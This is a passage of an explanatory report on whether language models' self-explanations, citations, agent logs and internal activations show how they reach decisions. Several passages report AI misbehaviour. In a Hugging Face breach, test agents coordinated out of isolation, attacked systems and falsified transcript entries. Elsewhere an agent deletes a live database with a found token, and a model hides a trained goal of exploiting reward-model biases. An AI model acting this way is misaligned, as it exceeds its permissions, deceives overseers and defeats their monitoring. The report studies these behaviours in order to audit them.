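*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its own decision helps a reader predict the model's answers to similar cases. It should help if the explanation reveals how the model makes its decisions.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases called for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether an employee would leave or a patient had heart disease. The second case in each pair was a real record that differed from the first in at most two facts. Each model answered the first case and explained its answer. Another language model then predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers used five predictor models and averaged their accuracy.

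The measure, normalised simulatability gain, is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant with high debt and a short credit history. A colleague who sees only the application and the refusal predicts the model's decisions on 100 similar applications and gets 70 right. The model explains that it refused because the combination of high debt and a short history was too risky. With this explanation, the colleague gets 79 right. The colleague gained 9 out of a possible 30, so the explanation scores 30%. The score would be negative if the explanation led the colleague to make more mistakes.

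Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. The normalised gain was smallest on moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, and largest on diabetes, at 42.8%. The gains fall short of 100% partly because the models' answers vary from run to run, and no explanation can make that random variation predictable. This limited Qwen3-32B's possible score to 77.8%, but its explanations achieved only 35.6%.

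An outsider's plausible guess at a model's reasons might also improve predictions. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another developer's model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations scored higher in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is evidence that they contain some information about the model's decisions that an outsider's explanations lack. However, the outsiders' explanations produced around nine-tenths of the gain, scoring 28.0% to 33.2% compared with 30.2% to 35.9%. Most of the benefit therefore came from a sensible account of the case, which another model could supply, and only a small part depended on the model explaining itself.

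Some explanations made a model's decisions harder to predict. Across the ten models for which Mayne and colleagues list the rate, 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations, depending on the model, left all five predictors wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it would avoid actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, though the numbers were still equal.

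### Why the cue tests and the predictive test differ

The two kinds of test measure different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. A cue test examines one influence that the researcher chose because the model ought to disclose it. The predictive test averages over many ordinary changes, such as a different age or level of education. If religion changes only a few loan decisions in a hundred, an explanation that leaves it out can still predict most of the others.

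Mayne and colleagues consider cue tests a poor long-term measure, because better models should stop being influenced by cues, leaving the tests nothing to detect. That hasn't happened yet with the models in Dhoot and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-5.5 had the largest unmentioned effect. But the objection applies to any low result, because a model that ignores cues will do well on these tests even if its explanations of ordinary decisions are useless.

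The predictive test has a weakness too, because it can miss small biases. Mayne and colleagues found that features such as education tended to account for misleading explanations in income predictions, while sex and race had little effect. They infer that models mostly struggle to describe complicated reasoning and are not hiding social bias. This may be right for their tasks, but an average over many kinds of change could easily miss shifts of a few percentage points, like those Arcuschin and colleagues detected using thousands of paired applications.

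A loan officer could therefore use a self-explanation as a rough guide to how the model will treat similar applicants. But the explanation is poor evidence that the applicant's name or religion didn't affect the decision. The predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study were language models, so a loan officer might gain more or less from the same explanation.

### Training models to give faithful explanations

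If models can learn to write convincing explanations, developers might be able to train them to write faithful ones. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They inserted a word or a hint into a question, recorded whether the model's answer changed, and asked the model to explain its answer. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion if the insertion had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it hadn't.

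In one example, someone stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that the person wants to be helpful. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". If the model now answers that the person wants to take credit, a faithful explanation of that answer would mention the secrecy.

Cheah and colleagues measured success by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the model's answer and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion. A model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, scores 0, and a perfectly faithful one scores 1. When the insertions were randomly chosen words, training by reward brought Llama to 0.536 and Qwen to 0.404. If insertions change half the answers and the two kinds of mistake are equally common, then at a score of 0.536, 77% of explanations correctly indicate whether the insertion changed the answer, compared with 50% for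 guessing.

Training the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer made them much better at detecting such influences. Their written explanations still failed to mention these influences, and getting them to do so required rewarding the explanations themselves.

The gains from rewards carried over to new sets of questions, where the best score was 0.691. That score is less reliable than the ones for random words, because the paper gives the same number for both training methods. The gains barely carried over to new kinds of influence. Llama, trained on random words, scored only 0.178 on hints such as "my teacher believes the answer is A", or about 59% by the same calculation. Qwen showed no transfer, and training on hints didn't help either model with random words.

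A lender needs this second kind of transfer most, because it can't train a model on every improper influence in advance. The gains themselves are also in doubt. Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions mattered before training and did not update the record as the models changed, so the models may have partly learned to match old answers. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which are less likely to mention something irrelevant but may give a reader less information.

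### What a deployer can test

A deployer can run similar tests without access to the model's parameters by changing one fact in a real case, running both versions through the model, and comparing the decisions with the stated reasons.

| | The explanation cites the fact | The explanation doesn't cite the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **The decision changes** | The explanation passes this test | The explanation may have left out a cause |
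| **The decision stays the same** | The fact may not have mattered, or another reason may have been enough by itself | No problem found |

Comparing one pair of cases proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and Herrewijnen and colleagues note that even removing a comma can change its output. The lender should therefore run each version several times and include a control that rewords the application without changing any facts. If rewording reverses as many decisions as changing the postcode does, the lender has no evidence that the postcode matters.

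Testing many cases also helps separate a real influence from random variation. Suppose a lender changes only the postcode in 400 applications. The model approves 24 applicants only with the first postcode and 8 only with the second. Random variation should produce roughly equal numbers in each direction, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would arise by chance about 7 times in 1,000. The net difference is 16 approvals, or 4 percentage points. If the explanations mention the postcode in only 3 of the 32 pairs where the decision changed, the lender has good evidence that they leave out a real influence.

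A lender that tests many factors will find some uneven splits by luck, so it needs stronger evidence for each. Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% limit by the number of factors they test. With 20 factors the limit would be 0.25%, and the postcode result, at about 0.7%, would no longer pass. The lender would need more applications to tell whether the postcode split was luck.

The lender should also test the reasons the model does give. If the stated reason is high debt, the lender can lower the debt figure in the application and see whether the refusal stands. When the model gives two reasons, the lender should change each factor alone and then both together, because either might have been enough for a refusal.

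Gema and colleagues' results suggest placing the altered fact where an agent would normally find it, such as in an email or a customer record. A test that puts everything in the user's message could make the agent's reasoning look more open than it will be in use.

The test covers only the facts that someone thinks to change. A language model can help generate candidates. In Arcuschin and colleagues' work, these included writing style and command of English as well as the obvious protected traits. Staff who handle applications may think of others. The lender also has to repeat the tests when the provider changes the model, because a good result for one model is weak evidence about the next, even from the same developer. In Dhoot and colleagues' experiment, unmentioned use of the simple cue was 3 points above the baseline for gpt-oss-120b and 38 points above it for GPT-5.5, both from OpenAI.

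## What do cited sources and activity logs show?

A model's stated reasons are hard to check, so many businesses offer other evidence instead. A chatbot that answers questions about a shop's refund policy may link to the documents its answer draws on, and an agent that issues refunds may keep a log of its actions.

### How an answer gets its citations

Most systems that cite documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The business first splits its documents into short passages. When a customer asks a question, a search program picks the passages that match best, numbers them and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer with a passage number after each statement, and the software turns the numbers into links. The model produces these numbers the same way it produces any other text, and nothing in the process records which passage influenced which statement.

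Other systems add citations after the model has written its answer, using a second search to find documents that match it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls these citations "unfaithful to the model by design", because the second search played no part in producing the answer.

Someone checking a citation can ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the statement and whether the model used it.

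The easiest check is whether a cited source exists. Wallat and colleagues note that models without a search component, such as early versions of ChatGPT, commonly invented titles, authors and links. In a RAG system, the software can reject any citation number that doesn't match a passage in the prompt, but this won't catch an invented source that the model mentions in a sentence without a number.

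To measure support, researchers often have a second model judge whether the cited passage implies the statement. They report precision, the share of citations that are correct, and recall, the share of statements with a correct citation. If an answer makes five statements and cites one source for each of four, and three of those sources support their statements, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. Trivial citations can inflate these figures. Wallat and colleagues give the example of an answer about how long a character in a novel was in a coma. It had five citations for the word "novel" and the book's title, which was already in the question, but none for "three months". A supported statement can also be false, for instance if the passage comes from an outdated refund policy.

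A citation is faithful if the model used the source to produce its answer. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a passage containing that fact. It may have taken the answer from the passage, or it may have learned it in training and then found a passage that matched. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same answer and the same correct citation in both cases.

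### Testing whether the model used the source

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation by copying a short phrase from a model's answer into a different passage and running the question again. If a model cites passages for their meaning, the added phrase should not make it switch to the altered passage. The model they tested, Command R+, cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was a random document.

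*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

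As a control, Khan and Bhuyan also subtracted the rate at which the model would have cited the passage without the planted words. The table shows the results for relevant passages that the model had not cited before.

| Question set | Source of passages | Citations that moved to the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 14.0% (52 of 371) |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% (64 of 433) |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% (29 of 319) |
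| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9% (25 of 864) |

The control was zero in this version of the test, so it doesn't explain the gap between these figures and Wallat and colleagues' 57%. The experiments used different models and prompts, and Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the original statement reappeared. A business therefore can't assume that any of these figures applies to its own system.

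Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on RAGTruth. The experiment could have missed an improvement of less than about 7 points. It also gave every model the same five passages, so the agents might behave differently when they search for themselves.

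A model that cites a passage containing the planted words could just be following an instruction to answer from the passages, as Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge. The test can also miss post-rationalisation, because a model that answers from memory may still cite the passage that best supports its answer. So these percentages show how easily matching words can move a citation, but are only a rough guide to how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

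Removing documents tests their influence more directly. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) describes an experiment on 200 yes-or-no questions, in which researchers asked a model which document mattered most to its answer. They compared its choice with the document that had the largest measured effect:

effect of document j = | P(yes, without document j) − P(yes, with all documents) |

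Suppose an agent approves a refund 90% of the time when it has all the documents, 85% without the returns policy and 30% without the customer's email. Removing the email lowers the approval rate by 60 percentage points and removing the policy lowers it by only 5, so an agent that named the policy as decisive would be wrong. The researchers concluded that they could not rely on models' own reports of which document mattered. Removing documents one at a time can also miss a document's influence, because if two documents contain the same rule, removing either may change nothing.

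*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone cannot show whether a model used a document, because the model can write identical text from memory. This is true of a single answer, but a business can learn more by changing the document and asking again. For example, it could change "30 days" to "45 days" in a test copy of its refund policy. If the chatbot still answers "30 days" and cites the altered passage, it did not get its answer from that passage.

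A customer who only wants to know the refund rule needs a current source that supports the answer, and may not care whether the model used that source. The business has more reason to care, because a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old rule after the policy changes.

### What an agent's log should contain

When an AI agent issues a refund, the language model writes a request, called a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's next prompt. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses "harness" to mean all the code that runs between calls to the model. The harness can record the tool call and its result, which are events. It can also record the model's explanation for the call, but this establishes only that the model wrote the explanation, which may leave out what influenced the decision.

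A useful record of one decision contains:

- the customer's messages and any attached files;
- the exact model version and its settings;
- the instructions the business had given the model at the time;
- the text of each retrieved document, since the page behind a link may change;
- every tool call, with the values sent and the result returned;
- every approval, with the name of the person who gave it and what they could see;
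- the final output and what happened as a result.

Each log entry also needs a timestamp. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends much the same list to agent developers, and makes deployers responsible for protecting the logs and adapting them to their own use. It also recommends reasoning traces that include how retrieved information influenced decisions. A harness cannot observe that influence, so a log can contain only the model's description of it.

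According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, when researchers checked existing agent logs against safety rules, the logs rarely included approvals and never included times. Nobody could use such a log to check a rule like "no refund before a supervisor approves it". Finding a mistake in a long log is also hard. On a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, the best of three early methods identified the step that caused the failure in 14.2% of cases.

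A log is also weak evidence if someone can edit it unnoticed. Giving each entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code helps protect against this, because a later change will no longer match the codes that follow. In tests reported in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), checking each action before it ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is a poor reason not to keep such records. However, the codes can't show whether an entry was already false when the harness wrote it.

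### One refund, step by step

Suppose a shop takes back unwanted goods within 30 days and faulty goods within six months, and requires a supervisor to approve any refund over £100. Its agent handles a request about a £120 jacket.

| Time | Logged entry |
|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | The customer writes that the zip broke and threatens to post a bad review |
| 10:02:14 | The agent looks up the order, and the database returns "£120, delivered 41 days ago" |
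| 10:02:16 | A search returns version 7 of the returns policy |
| 10:02:21 | The agent writes that the jacket is faulty, so the six-month rule applies |
| 10:06:40 | A supervisor approves the refund |
| 10:06:42 | The agent calls the refund tool, and the payment system confirms £120 |
| 10:06:45 | The agent tells the customer and links to the policy |

The log shows how much the shop paid and when, which policy was in the agent's prompt, and that the approval came before the payment. It can also disprove statements about what the agent did. If the agent had written that it examined a photograph of the zip, but the log showed no tool call to open one, that would be strong evidence that the statement was false.

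The log doesn't show whether the zip was really broken, since the only evidence is the customer's message. It also doesn't show why the agent recommended the refund. The six-month rule would justify it, but the threat of a bad review might have been the real cause, and the log would look the same. To find out, the shop could run the case many times with and without the threat.

The approval entry shows that the supervisor approved the refund, but not whether they read the file. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which ordinary system logs don't capture. The shop could record which documents the supervisor opened, though it still wouldn't know how carefully they read them.

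A log may not show that an agent was involved. Abdelwahab, writing on the blog of the hosting company Railway, describes an agent that found an access token on a customer's computer and used it to delete a live database, whose data Railway later recovered. The token was valid, so Railway's system treated the request like any other authorised request. Logs can distinguish an agent's actions from those of staff if the business gives each agent its own credentials and keeps other people's credentials out of the agent's reach.

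### Why a replay may give a different result

The shop might try to settle a dispute by rerunning the logged case. An exact repeat requires the same model, the same prompt and no randomness. Khan and Bhuyan could rely on exact repeats because they ran a fixed, openly available model and had it choose the most probable token every time. Few deployed agents meet all these conditions.

Most language models choose tokens partly at random. If the agent approves this refund 80% of the time, it will refuse it in about one replay in five, and a set of five replays will all end in approval about a third of the time. Longer tasks are harder to repeat. If each of ten steps independently has a 95% chance of repeating, the whole sequence will repeat only about 60% of the time.

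The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model since the decision, so the log needs to record the exact version. Even then, the shop can use that version only while the provider offers it.

The data will have changed too. The order database now lists the jacket as refunded, which might lead the agent to refuse the request. The shop should therefore give the agent the saved tool results and policy text instead of letting it query the live systems, and disconnect the refund tool so that the test doesn't pay the customer twice.

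A replay can produce a different result even when the log is accurate, and a matching result does not confirm the agent's stated reason. With the original model and data, the shop can run the case many times to estimate how often the agent would have approved the refund, and so whether the decision was typical or unusual.

### The AI Act's record-keeping duty

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must make the system traceable to a degree appropriate to its purpose. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, they must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use.

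The duty takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants. The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products such as machinery and medical devices. An ordinary refund agent would probably fall under neither annex.

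Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Their logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A lender has to work out for itself which events are relevant to monitoring its credit model. The article doesn't require logs to explain decisions, so a lender could comply fully and still not know why its model refused someone.

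### What records showed about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack until OpenAI came forward.

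Investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research then examined OpenAI's own records, including about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators could also put the main events in order and attribute about 95% of the agents involved to one internal research model.

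The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Most transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity. The investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the material because there was far too much for three people. Those agents made mistakes, including one that missed a large amount of data, and nobody noticed the omission for some time.

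In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified entries to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The examples the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. They found no case of an agent successfully editing a transcript afterwards, but could not rule it out. A logged tool call is therefore good evidence of an event only if the agent cannot interfere with the recording. To check the refund, the shop could compare its agent's log with the payment company's own records.

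The investigators were more cautious about motive, writing that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They based this on the agents' messages and reasoning. Such records are stronger evidence when many separate ones agree, but they are still the agents' own accounts. Reproducing the behaviour could test this explanation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved. After this attack, OpenAI deactivated the main model and restricted researchers' access to it.

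## Can researchers read the reasons inside the model?

A log records a model's inputs and outputs, and the model's stated reasons are part of the output. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can also record what happens in between. For every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. These are easy to record, but they have no labels, and nobody designed them to be meaningful to people.

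Researchers use three main techniques to make sense of activations. Probes test whether the activations contain particular information. Sparse autoencoders split them into parts that people can try to name, and circuit tracing follows how those parts affect one another and the model's answer.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Suppose a bank wants to detect complaints in the messages customers send to its chatbot. It labels a set of messages as complaints or not, runs them through the language model, and saves the activations from one layer. It then trains the probe to predict the labels from those activations, without changing the language model.

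The simplest probe calculates

probability = σ(w·x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model had only three activations, 1.2, 0.4 and 2.0, and the probe had weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the sum would be 2.4 − 0.4 + 1 − 1 = 2. The probe would give an 88% chance that the message was a complaint.

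A simple probe takes almost no compute to run and can learn from tens to hundreds of labelled examples, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026).

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model used it. A probe might detect an applicant's religion because the application mentions it, even if religion had no effect on the lender's decision. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats prediction and mechanism as separate claims that need separate evidence.

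### Probes as alarms

Businesses have so far used probes mainly to flag dangerous or sensitive text, which doesn't require the probes to explain anything. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind probes that Google has deployed in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model read every request could double the cost. Gemini produces its activations anyway, so the only extra cost of a probe is running it. The best probes performed about as well as the language models that Google tested as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using a probe for the clear cases and a language model for the uncertain 8% gave the lowest error rate, though the margins of error were wide.

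Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One reason is that a simple probe averages its scores over all the tokens. If 20 tokens in a harmful passage score +5 each and 1,980 harmless tokens score −1 each, the average is −0.94, and the request looks safe. Kramár and colleagues got better results from probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches of text. These changes did little to stop attackers who kept adjusting their prompts until one got through.

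An operator must also choose the score at which a probe raises an alarm, and a probe that ranks cases well may have no useful setting. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on an agent that had just read text containing malicious instructions. The agent attempted each task ten times. One probe had an AUC of 0.922 for predicting in which attempts the agent would carry out the instructions. Gao set the alarm threshold in advance, aiming for false alarms on at most 5% of tasks. At that threshold, the probe detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once.

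The sample of 38 is small and falls below the minimum of 40 that Gao set beforehand. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with the visible text caught 64% and 72% of the positive cases at the 5% setting, despite AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935. A business buying such a monitor should therefore ask how many cases it catches at a false-alarm rate the business can tolerate.

It should also ask whether the false-alarm rate is per step or per task. If a probe checks ten independent steps and has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

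### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone has trained it to find. Researchers can look for something unexpected by studying what each neuron responds to, but this is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens partly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of "features", most of which are zero for any given token. These features are patterns in the model's internal activity, unlike the inputs to which SHAP gives numbers. There are usually many more features than activations. The SAE reconstructs the activations h as

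ĥ = b + Dz

where z lists the strength of each feature, D holds the pattern of activations that belongs to each feature, and b is a constant. Training makes the average of this sum as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Ω(z)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, Ω(z), penalises using many features or strong ones, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

For example, suppose a model has two activations, 3 and 4, and the SAE has three features with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could reproduce the activations exactly with 3 units of the first feature and 4 of the second, or with 5 units of the third alone. The penalty favours the third feature because the SAE then uses one feature instead of two. In this way, an SAE can find three features in two activations.

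Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a name weak if it rests only on selected examples. A better test is to use the name to predict which new texts will activate the feature and which texts that nearly fit the description won't. Even then, an inactive feature doesn't prove that the information is absent. A feature for debt might stay at zero because a more specialised feature for credit-card debt activates instead.

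Automatic measures of how interpretable the features are can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which, in several settings, SAEs got similar scores on trained models and on models with random parameters. A high score therefore doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model has learned.

### When simple methods do as well

If SAEs separate a model's concepts, their features should make better inputs for a probe than raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks. It compared choosing the most promising of five ordinary kinds of probe for each task with choosing from a set that also included SAE probes. With plenty of data, an SAE probe was selected for 14 tasks, and average performance was slightly worse than with the ordinary probes alone. SAE probes brought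 no meaningful improvement when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. On text that differed from the training data, they often did worse than plain logistic regression.

SAEs have also performed worse than a simpler method for controlling models. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test in which the goal was to make a model answer in a chosen language. Adjusting the raw activations scored 84.5, while adjusting SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods worked on different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

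The best-documented business deployment produced the opposite result. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. To protect customers' privacy, the developers trained the detectors on artificial messages. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports that probes using SAE features handled the change to real messages much better than ordinary probes did. Goodfire, which built the system with Rakuten, suggests that the result differed from earlier studies because this change was larger. The Japanese text and the need to classify individual tokens may also have contributed.

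The probes read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that runs alongside the one that answers customers. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96%. Llama itself scored 51% when asked to find the personal data. Larger language models did about as well as the probes but cost 10 to 500 times as much.

However, Goodfire also trained an ordinary text classifier for the task, considerably smaller than Llama. This classifier found as many items of personal data as the SAE probes when only exact matches counted, and more when partial matches counted too. In favor of the probes, Goodfire argues that a company can add more detectors cheaply once Llama is running. All these figures come from Goodfire and its client, so they need independent confirmation. They also measure only how well the system finds personal data in messages, so Rakuten can't use them to learn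 why its agents answer as they do.

### Changing a feature to see what happens

A researcher can test whether a feature affects a decision by changing the feature while the model is running. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant while a feature for the applicant's postcode is active. The researcher sets that feature to zero and lets the model finish. If the refusal becomes an approval, and equally large changes to unrelated features don't change the decision, the researcher has evidence that the postcode feature affected it.

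The edit must not damage the model in other ways. An SAE never reproduces the activations perfectly, so replacing them with its reconstruction could change the answer even if the feature were irrelevant. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids this:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the list of feature strengths after the change. The formula adds only the difference the change makes and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged, including the part the SAE did not capture.

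A successful edit can still mislead researchers about how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which the edited pattern had two components. One tracked the concept but didn't affect the answer, and the other could change the answer but was normally inactive. The edit transferred the signal from the first to the second, so it changed the answer through a route the model had not been using. Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a model ignores the postcode, because if the model uses it in two places, removing it from one may not change the answer.

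### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing tries to follow a whole chain of features from the prompt to the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the six-step method at Anthropic (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

1. Train a replacement for the parts of the model that process information at each token. The replacement does the same job with features that people can try to label. Anthropic used 30 million of them for its model Claude 3.5 Haiku.
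2. Run a prompt through the replacement, adding corrections wherever it differs from the original. A further mechanism, called attention, moves information between tokens, and researchers copy its settings from the original model.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature influences later ones. The influence is the feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection.
4. Delete the features and connections that contribute least to the answer. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and a fifth of the behaviour that the full diagram accounts for.
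5. Group similar features and label the groups by hand.
6. Change those features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

The last step is essential because the diagram describes the replacement, which could reach the same answer in a different way. In one example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Claude completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, since random damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. The diagram also showed the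 model using a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin at the same time.

A medical example comes closer to a business decision. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and other symptoms, and asked Claude which further symptom to check. Claude suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the prompt never mentioned it. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude instead suggested asking about a poor appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

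### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two routes at once. One estimated that the answer was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to establish that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the tracing showed the same two routes as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to do addition.

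Nobody could have found this mismatch by checking the explanation, because the answer is right and the method described would produce it. But one sum can't show how often such mismatches happen.

Tracing has also produced internal evidence of the behaviour that cue tests detect from a model's outputs. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a test in which Claude was given a difficult calculation and a hint about the answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, writing intermediate steps that would lead to it.

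### How much tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from the successes. Even in those, the diagrams captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the loss comes from the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested the largest replacement they had built for a small test model. Without corrections, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They had left out the easiest prompts, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. The corrections in step 2 make the outputs match, but nobody can interpret the corrections, so a diagram with large ones leaves much of the computation unexplained.

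The diagram also doesn't show why attention moved information from one token to another, only what information moved, because the researchers copy the attention settings from the original model. A lender might learn that information about the postcode reached the point where the model wrote its decision, but not why the model drew on the postcode instead of the repayment record.

The method is also slow. Anthropic estimates in its summary that each prompt takes a few hours of human work, even if it is only tens of words long. A loan application with bank statements could contain thousands of words.

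### Finding a hidden goal

Tracing might be more useful for investigating a model's general character than for explaining one decision. Lindsey and colleagues examined a version of Claude that Anthropic had deliberately trained to pursue a hidden goal. The goal was to exploit the biases of reward models, which developers often use to score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. This version of Claude tended not to reveal its goal when asked.

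Features representing these biases were active whenever the model was talking with a user, whatever the subject. In 50 answers to a request for a list of top law schools, the model added advice to call the emergency services about crimes 42% of the time and encouragement to vote 56% of the time. Both additions matched biases it had learned about. After the researchers suppressed the bias features, the figures fell to 6% and 0%.

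In the chocolate example, the model was asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup and answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", but the diagram showed that other routes had contributed more. The model had apparently also learned a direct link between cooking and recommending chocolate.

These researchers knew what Anthropic had trained the model to do, which must have made the relevant features easier to recognise. Lindsey and colleagues themselves warn against exaggerating how ready the method is for safety audits, because it would very likely miss important problems. They say an audit that finds nothing should reduce suspicion of a model only modestly.

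Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models have a serious hidden fault, and tracing finds the fault in 30 of them, with no false alarms. Of the 970 models that pass, 70 are still faulty, so a clean result lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to about 7%.

### The words a model is ready to use

A newer method, the Jacobian lens, gives results that are much quicker to read. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It converts activations from the middle of a model into a ranked list of the words those activations make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

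The researchers first measure how a small change in a layer's activations affects the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 varied prompts:

J = average of ( ∂h_final / ∂h_layer )

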